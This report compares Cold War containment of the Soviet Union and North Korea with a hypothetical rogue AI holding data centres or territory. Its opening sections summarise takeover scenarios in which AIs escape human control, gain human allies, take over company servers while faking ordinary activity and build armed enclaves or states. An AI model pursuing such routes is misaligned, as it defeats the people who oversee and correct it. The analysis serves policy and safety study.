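# Cold War containment as a model for living beside a rogue AI

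## What is containment, and what would it mean to contain a rogue AI?

Containment is the policy of stopping a hostile power from expanding while leaving it in place. The United States followed it towards the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, which began soon after the Second World War and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. The American diplomat George F. Kennan gave the policy its name. In a 1947 article, excerpted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War*, he called for "a long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The United States put the policy into practice by funding Greece and Turkey, then through the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Western Europe and the NATO alliance of 1949. In principle, the same idea could apply to an AI system that had escaped human control but commanded only a small part of the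 world's machines and territory.

Containment lies between rollback, which means driving a hostile power out of what it holds or destroying it, and accommodation, which means accepting its position and settling terms with it. Both alternatives had supporters in the late 1940s. The writer James Burnham wanted to use military force against Soviet power, and Henry Wallace, a former vice president, wanted friendly relations and trade. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, Kennan's biographer, describes containment in the Yale Journal of International Affairs interview *Cold War, Containment, and Grand Strategy* as a "third way" between appeasement and a third world war. The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* calls it "an obvious middle path", on which the United States would limit Soviet expansion and outlast a system more brittle than its own.

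In the Korean War, the United States tried both containment and rollback within a few months. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States at first fought only to push the invaders back across the 38th parallel, which would have left the North Korean government in place. After landing at Inchon that September, American and United Nations forces crossed the parallel to overthrow that government. China sent a large army that drove them back south, and President Truman returned to the narrower aim. The war ended in 1953 with Korea divided roughly where it had been before.

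The middle position is not sharply defined. *Strategies for Managing Rogue States* (2006), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, lists five options for dealing with an adversary: appeasement, engagement, containment, rollback and non-entanglement. The first two are roughly forms of accommodation. Containment can also lead to accommodation. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Kennan regarded successful containment as a precondition for negotiating, not an end in itself. Its advocates don't always like it much, either. In a Council on Foreign Relations piece by Robert Litwak and Bernard Gwertzman, Litwak recommended an updated containment of Iran and North Korea, which had by then tested nuclear weapons, over trying to overthrow their governments, but conceded that this was "making the best of a bad set of options". Governments often arrive at containment this way,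 preferring the adversary gone but judging the consequences of removing it too severe.

### An enclave in human territory

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims against the will of the people responsible for it, who can no longer correct it or switch it off. Its enclave consists of the machines, sites, organisations or territory it controls while humans control the rest.

Suppose such a system holds four or five data centres and the power plants that feed them. It might instead run a company whose directors sign whatever it drafts, or a weak state whose officials depend on it for money and protection. Humans hold everything else, including the chip factories, the armies, most of the world's computers and nearly all of its land. The governments know roughly where the AI is and that it is hostile, and the AI knows that they know.

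Containing this AI would mean letting it keep running where it is while blocking it from gaining more machines, money, sites or helpers. Rollback would mean bombing the data centres, cutting their power or retaking them by force. Accommodation would mean recognising the AI's control of the data centres and agreeing terms with it, perhaps including trade.

No rogue AI enclave exists, so any claim about one is an inference from the history of hostile states, theories of bargaining, scenarios or the behaviour of present AI systems. These are very unequal kinds of evidence. Every historical case of containment had humans on both sides. Scenarios can put an AI on one side, but their outcomes depend on what the writer assumed.

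AI engineers often use "containment" to mean keeping an AI inside a computer system by technical means, such as cutting its machine off from the internet or limiting what its software may do. This report calls that "confinement". Confinement is the job of whoever owns the hardware. In the case just described, the owners have already lost it, so confinement has failed and the remaining choices are political and military.

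### Comparing an AI with a hostile country

The closest match to this picture in the literature on AI risk is in the appendix to Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), which responds to the view that humans could always unplug the servers. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another. Most servers are in a few places, which humans could attack or shut down once the AIs' aim became obvious. So the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build weapons. They might get one through human allies who buy land and rent servers in their own names, by taking over a company's servers and faking the signs of ordinary work, or by making a deal with a government.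 Once the headquarters was established, he argues, the AIs could acquire enough destructive potential and enough human allies to make humans hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack "many relatively small countries" today.

Karnofsky also offers a rough guide to how many AIs such a place might house. He supposes a system that takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run, adapting both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Both figures are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to them. A small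 enclave would hold only a fraction of that hardware, but even one per cent of the copies would be several million workers, more than the population of many small countries.

Karnofsky describes the headquarters as a staging post from which the AIs expand until they can overpower everyone else, not as something humans could live beside. He also expects humans to be unsure what they are facing. They might see the AIs seeking autonomy and gathering resources without realizing how dangerous they had become. The site might officially be human property, be underground, or be one of many, some of them hidden on other people's computers. An enclave that both sides can locate would be easier to contain than this, so if containment fails there, it has little chance of working in the situation Karnofsky describes.

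In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein draws on political science to ask how AIs might acquire a state. They might do so gradually, starting with small joint actions such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They could then pool money for research that benefits them all, adopt rules for making collective decisions, and pay for AI police forces to protect them from hostile humans and other AIs. If those forces grew strong enough to resist a small human state, the AIs could impose taxes backed by the threat of force, and would then have most of what makes a government. Very large AI corporations could provide another route if they controlled enough resources to rival states. A third route is civil war in a country with weak political institutions, where victory for the AI side would create an AI state.

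Goldstein even suggests that humans might create such a state on purpose, and mentions Antarctica. He thinks a war over the borders of an AI territory would be easier to limit than a war without borders. This is close to containment, except that humans would hand over the territory in advance instead of finding that they had lost it.

None of these routes has a precedent, and Goldstein supports them with analogies to human strikers, rebels and governments. He also points out that AIs could fight without a state, as guerrillas do, from inside the countries where they already operate. That possibility is a problem for the whole comparison with Cold War containment. Asked whether containment could work on groups such as al-Qaeda, Gaddis replied that the policy "presumed the existence of a state in the first place". An AI that holds a territory or a group of buildings at least resembles a state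 in having something to surround, but a scattered population of AIs does not.

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. Amodei then lists five things that a major state's national security adviser should worry about. The first is the country's intentions, including whether it is hostile and whether it could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. The other four are that terrorists might exploit it, that a dictator or company might control it and use it to seize power, that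 it might wreck the economy by competing peacefully, and that its inventions might destabilise the world in indirect ways. Only the worry about intentions concerns a rogue AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the passage under "AI with nation-state power".

Amodei uses the comparison to convey how large the danger is, and he believes that people can overcome it if they act decisively. He doesn't ask how the adviser might coexist with such a hostile country for forty years. He also admits that the analogy is imperfect, since the motives of these geniuses could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to, and he compares the fear of that with earlier fears about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Either example serves his purpose, and his description fits an AI resembling either country.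 But Kennan, who designed containment for the Soviet Union, held that it could never have worked against Nazi Germany because, as Gaddis explains, Hitler had a timeline for aggression and believed that only he could carry it out.

### Two other uses of Cold War ideas

Cold War language turns up elsewhere in writing about AI, and two well-known proposals are easy to confuse with containing a rogue one.

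*Containment for AI*, by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2024), proposes containing a technology. Suleyman argues that inventions spread, as printing presses did in Europe, from Gutenberg's single press in the 1440s to around 1,000 fifty years later. He expects AI to spread in the same way and wants societies to keep the power to refuse some of its uses, through licensing, audits, treaties, safety engineering and critics on the staff of AI companies. He takes Kennan's broad mobilisation as a model, but says he does not mean Kennan's geopolitical doctrine or a sealed box for AI, although he thinks rogue AI malware would need such a box. The balance of power he has in mind is "between humans and their tools". A tool in this sense has no strategy of its own and cannot be party to a stand-off. Suleyman's programme might prevent an enclave if it worked perfectly, but it offers little guidance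 on what to do if one appeared anyway.

The other proposal is for governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance by building a vastly superhuman AI, its rivals sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Because states expect this, none dares to try. One reason for the threat is that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state. But the threat works on officials who are deciding whether to go ahead with a project, so once the AI is loose, this kind of deterrence has already failed. (The paper uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and small pariah states, not AIs.) Some of its practical advice would still matter to anyone facing an enclave.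 It recommends that governments know where the advanced AI chips are, and that data centres be built far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.

### How strong the AI would have to be

Goldstein explains why containment is only worth discussing for AIs within a certain range of power. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason about what an opponent will do, and have about human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk. If one took over a data centre, the owners or the police could take it back, so nobody would need a long-term policy for living with it. Strategic reasoning would no longer apply to a dramatically stronger system. Goldstein's example is a person stepping on an ant-hill. In models of conflict, each side loses something by fighting, so each has a reason to consider a settlement. As the gap in power grows, the stronger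 side's losses shrink towards nothing.

Containment would also fail against an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. The policy works, when it does, by making expansion impossible or by making the adversary lose more than it gains from expanding, and humans could do neither to such an AI. So containment applies only to an AI strong enough that destroying it would require great sacrifice, but weak enough that humans can still keep it from expanding.

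Goldstein calls this middle range "wide", but he gives no way of measuring it, and it's hard to see how anyone could at present. Ability is only part of an enclave's power. Karnofsky's AIs are individually no cleverer than people and become dangerous through their numbers, which depend on hardware. A few copies of a far more intelligent system might be weak for a while if they were short of chips and electricity. Amodei's country, with its fairly good chance of taking over the world, looks close to the upper end of the range or past it, but it might sit lower if its people had only a handful of buildings and no one would sell them anything. An enclave's place in the range therefore depends partly on what humans deny it, and could change as the AI improved. If a system crossed the middle range in a month, there would be no time for containment, which Kennan thought of as a long-term policy.

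The Soviet Union and North Korea both survived for decades beside stronger enemies without a general war. That alone doesn't show which circumstances were responsible or what harm the arrangement did, so both have to be worked out from the history before considering whether similar circumstances would exist with an AI. A threat would restrain the AI only if it cared enough about keeping what it had. In the Cold War, governments could hope that the other system would decay while they waited, but delay might instead help an AI that was improving itself. Governments also took days or weeks over many Cold War decisions, and an opponent that thinks ten times as fast may not allow them that long. A guarded border can stop an army, but it's much less clear what would stop software from copying itself across a network. Even if these problems could be solved, a truce would have to last between parties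 that might have no interests in common, and dozens of governments would have to keep to the policy while any one of them could bomb the AI's enclave or make a private deal with it.

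## What did containing the Soviet Union depend on?

Kennan based containment on his reading of the Soviet leaders' beliefs and habits, which he set out in two documents. In February 1946, while in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, he answered a question from Washington with *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State* (1946), now known as the Long Telegram. In July 1947 he published *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947) in Foreign Affairs under the pseudonym "X". The telegram explained Soviet behaviour but, according to The National Interest, offered only a rudimentary plan for dealing with it and never used the word "containment". President Truman's administration continued to waver between confrontation and collaboration through 1946, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). By the time the article appeared, Kennan was head of the State Department's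 Policy Planning Staff. He was soon identified as the author and, as Wright recounts in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, many readers took the article as a guide to official thinking.

### Kennan's argument

Kennan expected the Soviet leaders to stay hostile whatever the West did. Their doctrine was that socialist and capitalist countries could never live permanently at peace. Kennan disagreed, and told Washington that the two could coexist to the benefit of both, but he thought the leaders couldn't give the doctrine up. They had justified their dictatorship by pointing to capitalist enemies at home. Once they had announced that those enemies were destroyed, they could justify keeping a secret police only by pointing to a threat from abroad. Because the hostility came from inside Soviet politics, concessions would change little.

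The same doctrine made the leaders patient. It taught that capitalism was bound to collapse, so they had no deadline for overthrowing it and no reason to gamble with what they already held. They usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, and could do so without panic. An opponent with enough force would therefore seldom have to use it if he showed he was ready to. A single defeat would not discourage such people, so Kennan concluded that the West needed a policy it could keep up for years. Because they also cared about prestige, he thought Western governments should stay calm and word their demands so that Moscow could comply without humiliation.

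He then argued that the Soviet system was weaker than it looked. War and forced industrialisation had exhausted the population. Metalworking and machinery were overdeveloped compared with the rest of the economy, and the country had no real highway network. The Soviet state had also not found a safe way to replace its ruler. Its only transfer of supreme power, from Lenin to Stalin, had taken twelve years to consolidate, and millions of people had died in the process. Party membership had doubled in about eight years, and most members had never met the small group of leaders. Since the party allowed no other organisation to exist, a split within it might change Russia "overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest" of nations.

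Kennan finally connected these weaknesses to American policy. He supposed that the West could block Soviet expansion for ten to fifteen years, and he thought the frustration would promote either the breakup of Soviet power or its gradual mellowing. This was partly because communist theory depended on the decay of capitalism, so a confident and prosperous West would make Moscow's aims look futile and sap its supporters' enthusiasm.

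Kennan had evidence that the Soviet system was weak, but little evidence that stopping its expansion would make it weaker. This was the least supported part of his argument, and he admitted that nobody could prove or disprove the decay he suspected. The claim also fits poorly with his explanation of Soviet hostility. If the leaders needed a foreign enemy to justify their rule, an armed Western coalition would give them one. His advice to avoid threats and bluster reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

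### From economic aid to rearmament

In *Containment Then and Now* (1985), Kennan recalled that in 1946 he was afraid Communist parties controlled from Moscow would take power in exhausted countries such as Italy, France and Japan. He was not worried about a Soviet invasion, because the war had killed about 25 million Soviet people, and the country had almost no navy or strategic air force and had never tested an atomic bomb. He said that by "containment" he had meant making no more unnecessary concessions to Moscow and keeping it from dominating Western Europe and Japan.

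The Marshall Plan addressed that danger by helping economies recover, which made Communist promises less attractive. American officials who reviewed the policy in 1950 called the plan a major factor in checking Communism in Western Europe, though they were judging their own government's work.

Berlin was a more direct test. In June 1948 the Soviet authorities closed the land and water routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. An armed convoy would have risked a battle, and leaving would have handed over the city. Instead, American and British aircraft flew in food and coal for almost a year. Stalin could stop them only by shooting down unarmed transport planes, and in May 1949 he lifted the blockade. This closely fits Kennan's account, since the Soviets pressed where they saw an opening and backed off when continuing would have meant starting a war.

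The military side of containment grew much larger after that. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, three years earlier than forecasters had expected, and Communists were consolidating their rule over mainland China. Truman ordered a review of national strategy. Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff, directed the State Department's work on it, and in April 1950 officials produced a secret report, filed as NSC-68. Nitze and Drew (1994) reprint the report in *NSC-68*, with Nitze's account of how officials wrote it.

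NSC-68 called for using every means short of war to block Soviet expansion, expose false Soviet claims, make Moscow give up some of its control, and encourage weaknesses inside the Soviet system until its behaviour changed. Making Moscow give up control belongs more to rollback than to containment, and NSC-68 also proposed covert support for revolt in selected Soviet satellite states. In practice, American policy was never as cleanly separated from rollback as the definitions suggest.

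NSC-68 argued mainly that containment without superior military strength was "no more than a policy of bluff". The United States had atomic bombs but too few troops to meet a local attack locally, so it might have to choose between total war and an ineffective response to a small Soviet advance. NSC-68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious damage and make an American nuclear threat less believable. It rejected continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, and starting a preventive war, and recommended a rapid build-up by the United States and its allies.

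The report gave no cost estimate, because Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle the policy before arguing about money. The defence secretary had promised Truman that he would hold military spending to about $13 billion a year, while Nitze privately expected the build-up to need about $40 billion. Truman withheld approval in April and asked for cost estimates, and he might well have settled for much less if North Korea had not invaded the South in June. He accepted the report's conclusions that September. After Chinese troops attacked in November, the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to bring the programme forward by two years, and Truman eventually endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion for the 1951 fiscal year.

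The Korean War also showed what the drafters meant by meeting a local attack locally. American and allied troops fought on the ground in Korea without extending the war to the Soviet Union.

NSC-68 misjudged part of the Soviet threat. It relied on an intelligence estimate that the Soviet army had 175 combat-capable divisions. The intelligence agencies later found that only a third of these were at full strength, another third were at half strength, and the rest were skeleton units. Two of the government's best Soviet specialists, Kennan and Charles Bohlen, also objected to early drafts. Bohlen insisted that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, next about controlling their satellites, and only then about spreading their system. Nitze changed the wording but never satisfied either man.

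### Lippmann's objection and Kennan's complaint

The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked Kennan's "X" article within months of its publication. In a passage reprinted in *Cold War* (1947), he agreed with Kennan that nobody could charm or talk Soviet pressure out of existence, but he objected to Kennan's method of resisting it. In *Excerpts from The Cold War* (1947), he points out that a country that promises to meet pressure at "constantly shifting" points lets its opponent choose when and where each contest happens. To be present everywhere, the United States would have to pay weak and unreliable governments around the Soviet border. It would use up its strength and neglect its natural allies in the Atlantic countries, whose land would be the battlefield if a contest got out of hand, all in the hope that Soviet power might break up or mellow in ten or fifteen years.

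Lippmann wanted to concentrate on one problem, the presence of the Soviet army in the middle of Europe. He proposed a settlement under which Soviet, American and British forces would all leave the continent. The advantage of this plan was that any Soviet return would be an obvious invasion, which American air and sea power would deter. But it required Stalin to give up Eastern Europe, and Lippmann wanted to persuade him by building up the power to strike Soviet cities and industry. The plan was never tried, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

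Kennan accepted much of this. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997), he shared Lippmann's fear of propping up disreputable regimes and already regretted how universal Truman's promise of support had been. In 1967 he said he had meant "the political containment of a political threat" and should have explained what he meant by counterforce. American Foreign Relations' *Containment Reflections on Kennan's original meaning* reports that some scholars regard this explanation as disingenuous. His texts allow both readings. He put great weight on the health of Western societies and warned against threats, but he also called Soviet leaders "highly sensitive to logic of force" and set no limit on where the West should apply counterforce. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that this looseness in the doctrine led Kennan to later oppose many tactics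 used in containment's name.

In 1985 Kennan said he had never believed that Soviet leaders wanted to overrun Western Europe, and that they would not have attacked even without the nuclear deterrent. NSC-68, by contrast, said that Moscow held back only where it found both the will and the ability to resist. Decades without a Soviet invasion are consistent with both views, so they are poor evidence that threats prevented one. Berlin is better evidence that firmness mattered, because the Soviet government began putting pressure on the city and then stopped.

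Other critics thought the policy too timid. In *Containment or Liberation?* (1952), James Burnham proposed replacing containment with what he called liberation. The Kirk Center's *Kennan, Lippmann, Burnham, and the Great Strategy Debate* discusses his book alongside Lippmann's columns. In 1987, Ravenal's *An Alternative to Containment* still described two groups of critics, one that thought the policy had achieved too little and another that thought its costs and risks were excessive.

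### What the policy cost

The financial cost was large but bearable for a rich country. Nitze and Leon Keyserling, a presidential economic adviser, judged that the American economy could support a $40 billion defence budget if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. In the end, the government borrowed heavily, which Nitze blamed for persistent inflation.

People outside the two superpowers suffered most. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a general war with each other, but they armed, financed or fought for opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan and elsewhere. The Korean War probably killed more than two million people. The war in Vietnam killed about 58,000 Americans and, on most estimates, well over a million Vietnamese. The National Interest judges that containing the territorial spread of Communism "proved disastrous in Indochina" and broke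 up the bipartisan foreign-policy establishment in the United States. It also holds that supporters and sceptics of the Vietnam War could both have appealed to containment, which suggests that the doctrine gave little guidance on where to stop.

Leaving a hostile power in place also leaves people under its rule. Containment left Eastern Europeans under Soviet control, and when Hungarians rose against that control in 1956, the United States did not intervene. The policy also kept two nuclear-armed governments in a long confrontation that came close to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

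Whether all this was worth it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The National Interest's *Why Containment Can Stop the China Threat* concedes that Lippmann was right to expect great evils from the Cold War, but argues that the United States was right to accept them to avoid greater ones. This argument is persuasive for Western Europe, where the alternative might have been Soviet domination of rich industrial countries. It is much less persuasive for Vietnam, where the United States fought for years, North Vietnam won anyway, and the wider Western position survived.

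### Did containment bring down the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, forty-four years after Kennan's article. Historians disagree over how much containment had to do with it.

The West began with far greater resources. NSC-68 put Soviet output in 1949 at $65 billion and American output at $250 billion. The United States also produced about four times as much steel and more than five times as much electricity. The Soviet Union spent 13.8 per cent of its output on its military, about twice the American share of 6 to 7 per cent, but on these figures that came to only about $9 billion against $15 to 18 billion. NSC-68 judged, however, that each dollar bought more fighting power in the Soviet Union because living standards there were so low.

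These are rough estimates of a secretive economy. The analysts who made them expected the gap to narrow, because the Soviet Union was investing 26 per cent of its available resources and the United States 14 per cent of its output, and they did not conclude that the West could simply wait. The gap did narrow for a couple of decades, but Soviet growth then slowed badly in the 1970s and 1980s, while the country was still trying to match a much richer coalition in weapons.

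People who credit containment point to that burden. They argue that denying Moscow the industry of Western Europe and Japan left the Soviet Union competing from a smaller industrial base, and that keeping those countries prosperous gave Soviet citizens and officials a comparison that made their own system look bad. Repeated frustration abroad eventually produced leaders who wanted a different relationship with the West, which is close to what Kennan predicted.

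Other historians put more weight on causes inside the Soviet Union. Central planning worked better for building steel mills than for running a complex modern economy. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, chose reforms that weakened the party's control and then declined to use force to save Communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989. A different leader might have held on for much longer under the same outside pressure. Kennan's timing also counts against the simple explanation that containment caused the collapse. His ten to fifteen years would have ended between 1957 and 1962, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellites and gained an ally in Cuba. The party had also survived Stalin's death in 1953, one of the tests Kennan had placed most hope in.

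A third view is that military confrontation prolonged the Soviet system by giving its leaders the enemy they needed. Kennan's own explanation of Soviet hostility gives this view some support, but the view is hard to test because no one can observe how the Soviet Union would have developed without that confrontation.

Containment most plausibly helped by limiting what the Soviet Union could gain while problems of its own making accumulated. Outside pressure probably made those problems more expensive, but the evidence doesn't show that it created them or determined when the country collapsed. If so, containing an adversary does not by itself cause it to decay. Against an opponent without similar weaknesses, the same policy could have blocked expansion and still never ended.

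### Six conditions

The following list is this report's own summary of what containment seems to have depended on. One case cannot prove that every condition was necessary, and some were only partly met.

1. Time favours the containing side. The Western countries had more people, money and industry than the Soviet Union, and could afford to wait. This was true over four decades but not in every year. In 1950 American officials believed that the military balance was moving against them.

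2. The adversary yields to credible threats. Stalin gave up the Berlin blockade when continuing it meant firing first. A threat of this kind works only if the adversary has something it would hate to lose, and if Bohlen was right about Soviet priorities, the leaders valued their power at home above any gain abroad.

3. The containing side can see the adversary's expansion and block it. An army crossing a border is easy to recognise, while a foreign government's influence over a political party or trade union is much harder to trace. American knowledge was often poor, as the surprise over the atomic test and the miscounted divisions show, but it was good enough to notice the moves that mattered most. Export controls also let Western governments slow the flow of technology to the Soviet side.

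4. Crises leave time for human decision. The Berlin blockade lasted almost eleven months, and Truman took more than five to approve the conclusions of NSC-68. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, leaders had thirteen days after Kennedy learned of the missiles in which to argue and change their minds.

5. The two sides share some interest. Soviet and American leaders disagreed about nearly everything, but neither wanted to die in a nuclear war or rule what was left after one. That was enough to make some arms control agreements possible.

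6. Enough states keep to the policy. Kennan thought Soviet success would depend on how much "cohesion, firmness and vigor" the West could muster. Nitze's team worried that European governments would drift into neutrality if the United States could not protect them, and Lippmann that they would resent taking orders from Washington. Unanimity turned out to be unnecessary. France left NATO's military command in 1966 without leaving the alliance, and the rest of the coalition held.

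## What has containing North Korea achieved?

North Korea resembles an AI enclave more closely than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union led an alliance, controlled half of Europe and could hope to win a long contest. North Korea is small and poor, and it trades with almost nobody except China. South Korea has about twice as many people and an economy dozens of times larger, and the United States is bound by treaty to defend the South. Yet the North Korean government has survived beside these opponents for more than seventy years. An AI holding a few data centres would likewise survive only while the humans around it judged that removing it would do too much damage.

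### A line that held

The armistice of July 1953 ended the fighting in the Korean War without settling the dispute behind it. Military commanders signed it for the United Nations forces, North Korea and the Chinese troops. South Korea refused to sign, and no peace treaty has replaced it. Each side pulled back two kilometres from a line close to where the armies stood, leaving a buffer strip about 250 kilometres long across the peninsula. The United States then signed a defence treaty with South Korea and has kept troops there since.

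North Korea has not sent an army to conquer the South since the Korean War, but it has attacked the South many times. In 1968 its commandos came close to the South Korean president's residence before police stopped them. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Later that year, North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island.

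American protection of South Korea is probably a large part of why the North has not invaded again. The North attacked in 1950, a year after American combat troops had left and before any treaty obliged the United States to defend the South, and it has not invaded since the troops and the treaty have been in place. The South's growing strength may also have discouraged an attack, as may Soviet and Chinese reluctance to back a second war. The Korean case is still better evidence for deterrence than the absence of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because North Korea had already shown that it was willing to attack.

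### The strike that the United States considered in 1994

Guarding the line did not stop North Korea from building weapons behind it. By the early 1990s the country had a working reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, and could extract plutonium for bombs from its spent fuel. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2017) show that President George H. W. Bush's administration knew North Korea might be negotiating in bad faith, but still thought talks were the best approach. Even Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, rejected the use of force.

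The next administration came much closer to using it. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* reports a later commentary on the crisis by William Perry, President Clinton's defence secretary, and Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary. North Korea had expelled the international inspectors from Yongbyon and was a few months from extracting enough plutonium for about six bombs. Perry and Carter spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing plans to strike the nuclear facilities and to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that "probably would have followed".

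The Pentagon expected 52,000 American service members to be killed or wounded in the first three months of that war, and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, according to Newser, which relays an Associated Press story. Civilian and North Korean losses would have added to these. The figures are for a full-scale war, so they apply to a strike only if North Korea responded with full force. Nobody could be sure that it would, but Perry and Carter evidently thought it likely.

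Seoul was the main reason a war would have done so much damage. The city and its suburbs hold close to half of South Korea's population, and the city centre is only about 50 kilometres from the armistice line. North Korea had placed long-range guns and rocket launchers near the line, so it could threaten millions of people without a nuclear weapon or a modern air force. The South Korean defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April 1994 that "if there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out" (National Security Archive, 2014). An AI enclave with no such city in reach would lack this protection, at least at first.

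Clinton's advisers also thought it was dangerous to leave the programme alone. In a 1999 book quoted in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025), Perry described a White House meeting at which they were about to give the president a choice between a "disastrous" option, letting North Korea acquire a nuclear arsenal, and an "unpalatable" one, blocking it at the risk of war. Clinton never had to order a strike, because former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and helped arrange a deal with North Korea's founding leader, Kim Il Sung. The casualty estimates clearly made force unattractive, but the outcome doesn't prove that they would have stopped Clinton from using it. In 2017 remarks carried by infonews.ca, Perry insisted that the United States had "really meant" its promise not to permit a North Korean bomb.

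### What the Agreed Framework promised

The deal became the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in October 1994. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, it ended an 18-month crisis. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme. KEDO, the international consortium that was to carry out much of the agreement, says the freeze covered a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction, and a partly finished plant for extracting plutonium.

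In return, North Korea was to receive two modern reactors by 2003, of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Until the first was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, North Korea had to comply fully with international inspections only once a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Each side would therefore wait years for the other's most valuable concession.

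This was accommodation as much as containment, and it kept the plutonium plants at Yongbyon frozen for about eight years. But the new reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor at Yongbyon. The consortium never finished either of the new reactors. The agreement had stopped production where inspectors could watch, but it gave them little chance of finding a second programme elsewhere.

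### From the first test to about sixty warheads

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. By the end of 2017 it had carried out six nuclear tests and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which published it, is a group of eleven governments, led by the United States and its allies, that reports on breaches of the sanctions on North Korea.

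North Korea first tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, firing three almost straight up so that they came down in nearby seas. Outside analysts calculated from the height of the third that it could reach any part of the continental United States on a flatter path, though perhaps not with a heavy warhead. North Korea declared a pause in these tests in 2018 but resumed them in 2022. It has since tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which are harder to find and destroy in time because crews don't have to fuel them before launch. A law of September 2022 allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances.

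Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough nuclear material for at least 90. They expect the stockpile to grow. The institute's estimate is 10 warheads higher than a year earlier and 30 higher than in 2023, according to the Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*.

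Other estimates differ widely. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that President Trump put the number of warheads at 57 in August 2026. The next day, South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers that it was generally believed to be between 80 and 120. Governments have watched North Korea by satellite for decades and can readily see an army massing at the border. But they can't count the warheads inside a factory, and North Korea's closest opponents still disagree by as much as about a factor of two on how many it has of its most important weapon.

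### How the sanctions work

The United Nations Security Council responded to the 2006 test with sanctions, and it had adopted ten sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017. The early ones aimed mostly at weapons, barring countries from selling North Korea tanks, aircraft and missile parts or buying arms from it. Later resolutions also aimed at North Korea's income. They banned its main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019. They also limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. The sanctions were meant to make weapons parts harder to obtain and leave the government with less money to buy them, in the hope that it would eventually prefer a deal.

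These resolutions bind every member of the United Nations, but the organisation has no customs service or navy, so each government has to search ships, close bank accounts and refuse work permits itself. From 2009, a panel of experts investigated breaches for the Council and published its findings. The panel could embarrass a government that ignored the rules but couldn't punish it. Sanctions made selling to North Korea riskier, but they also gave smugglers a reason to do it, because North Korea would often pay more than the market price.

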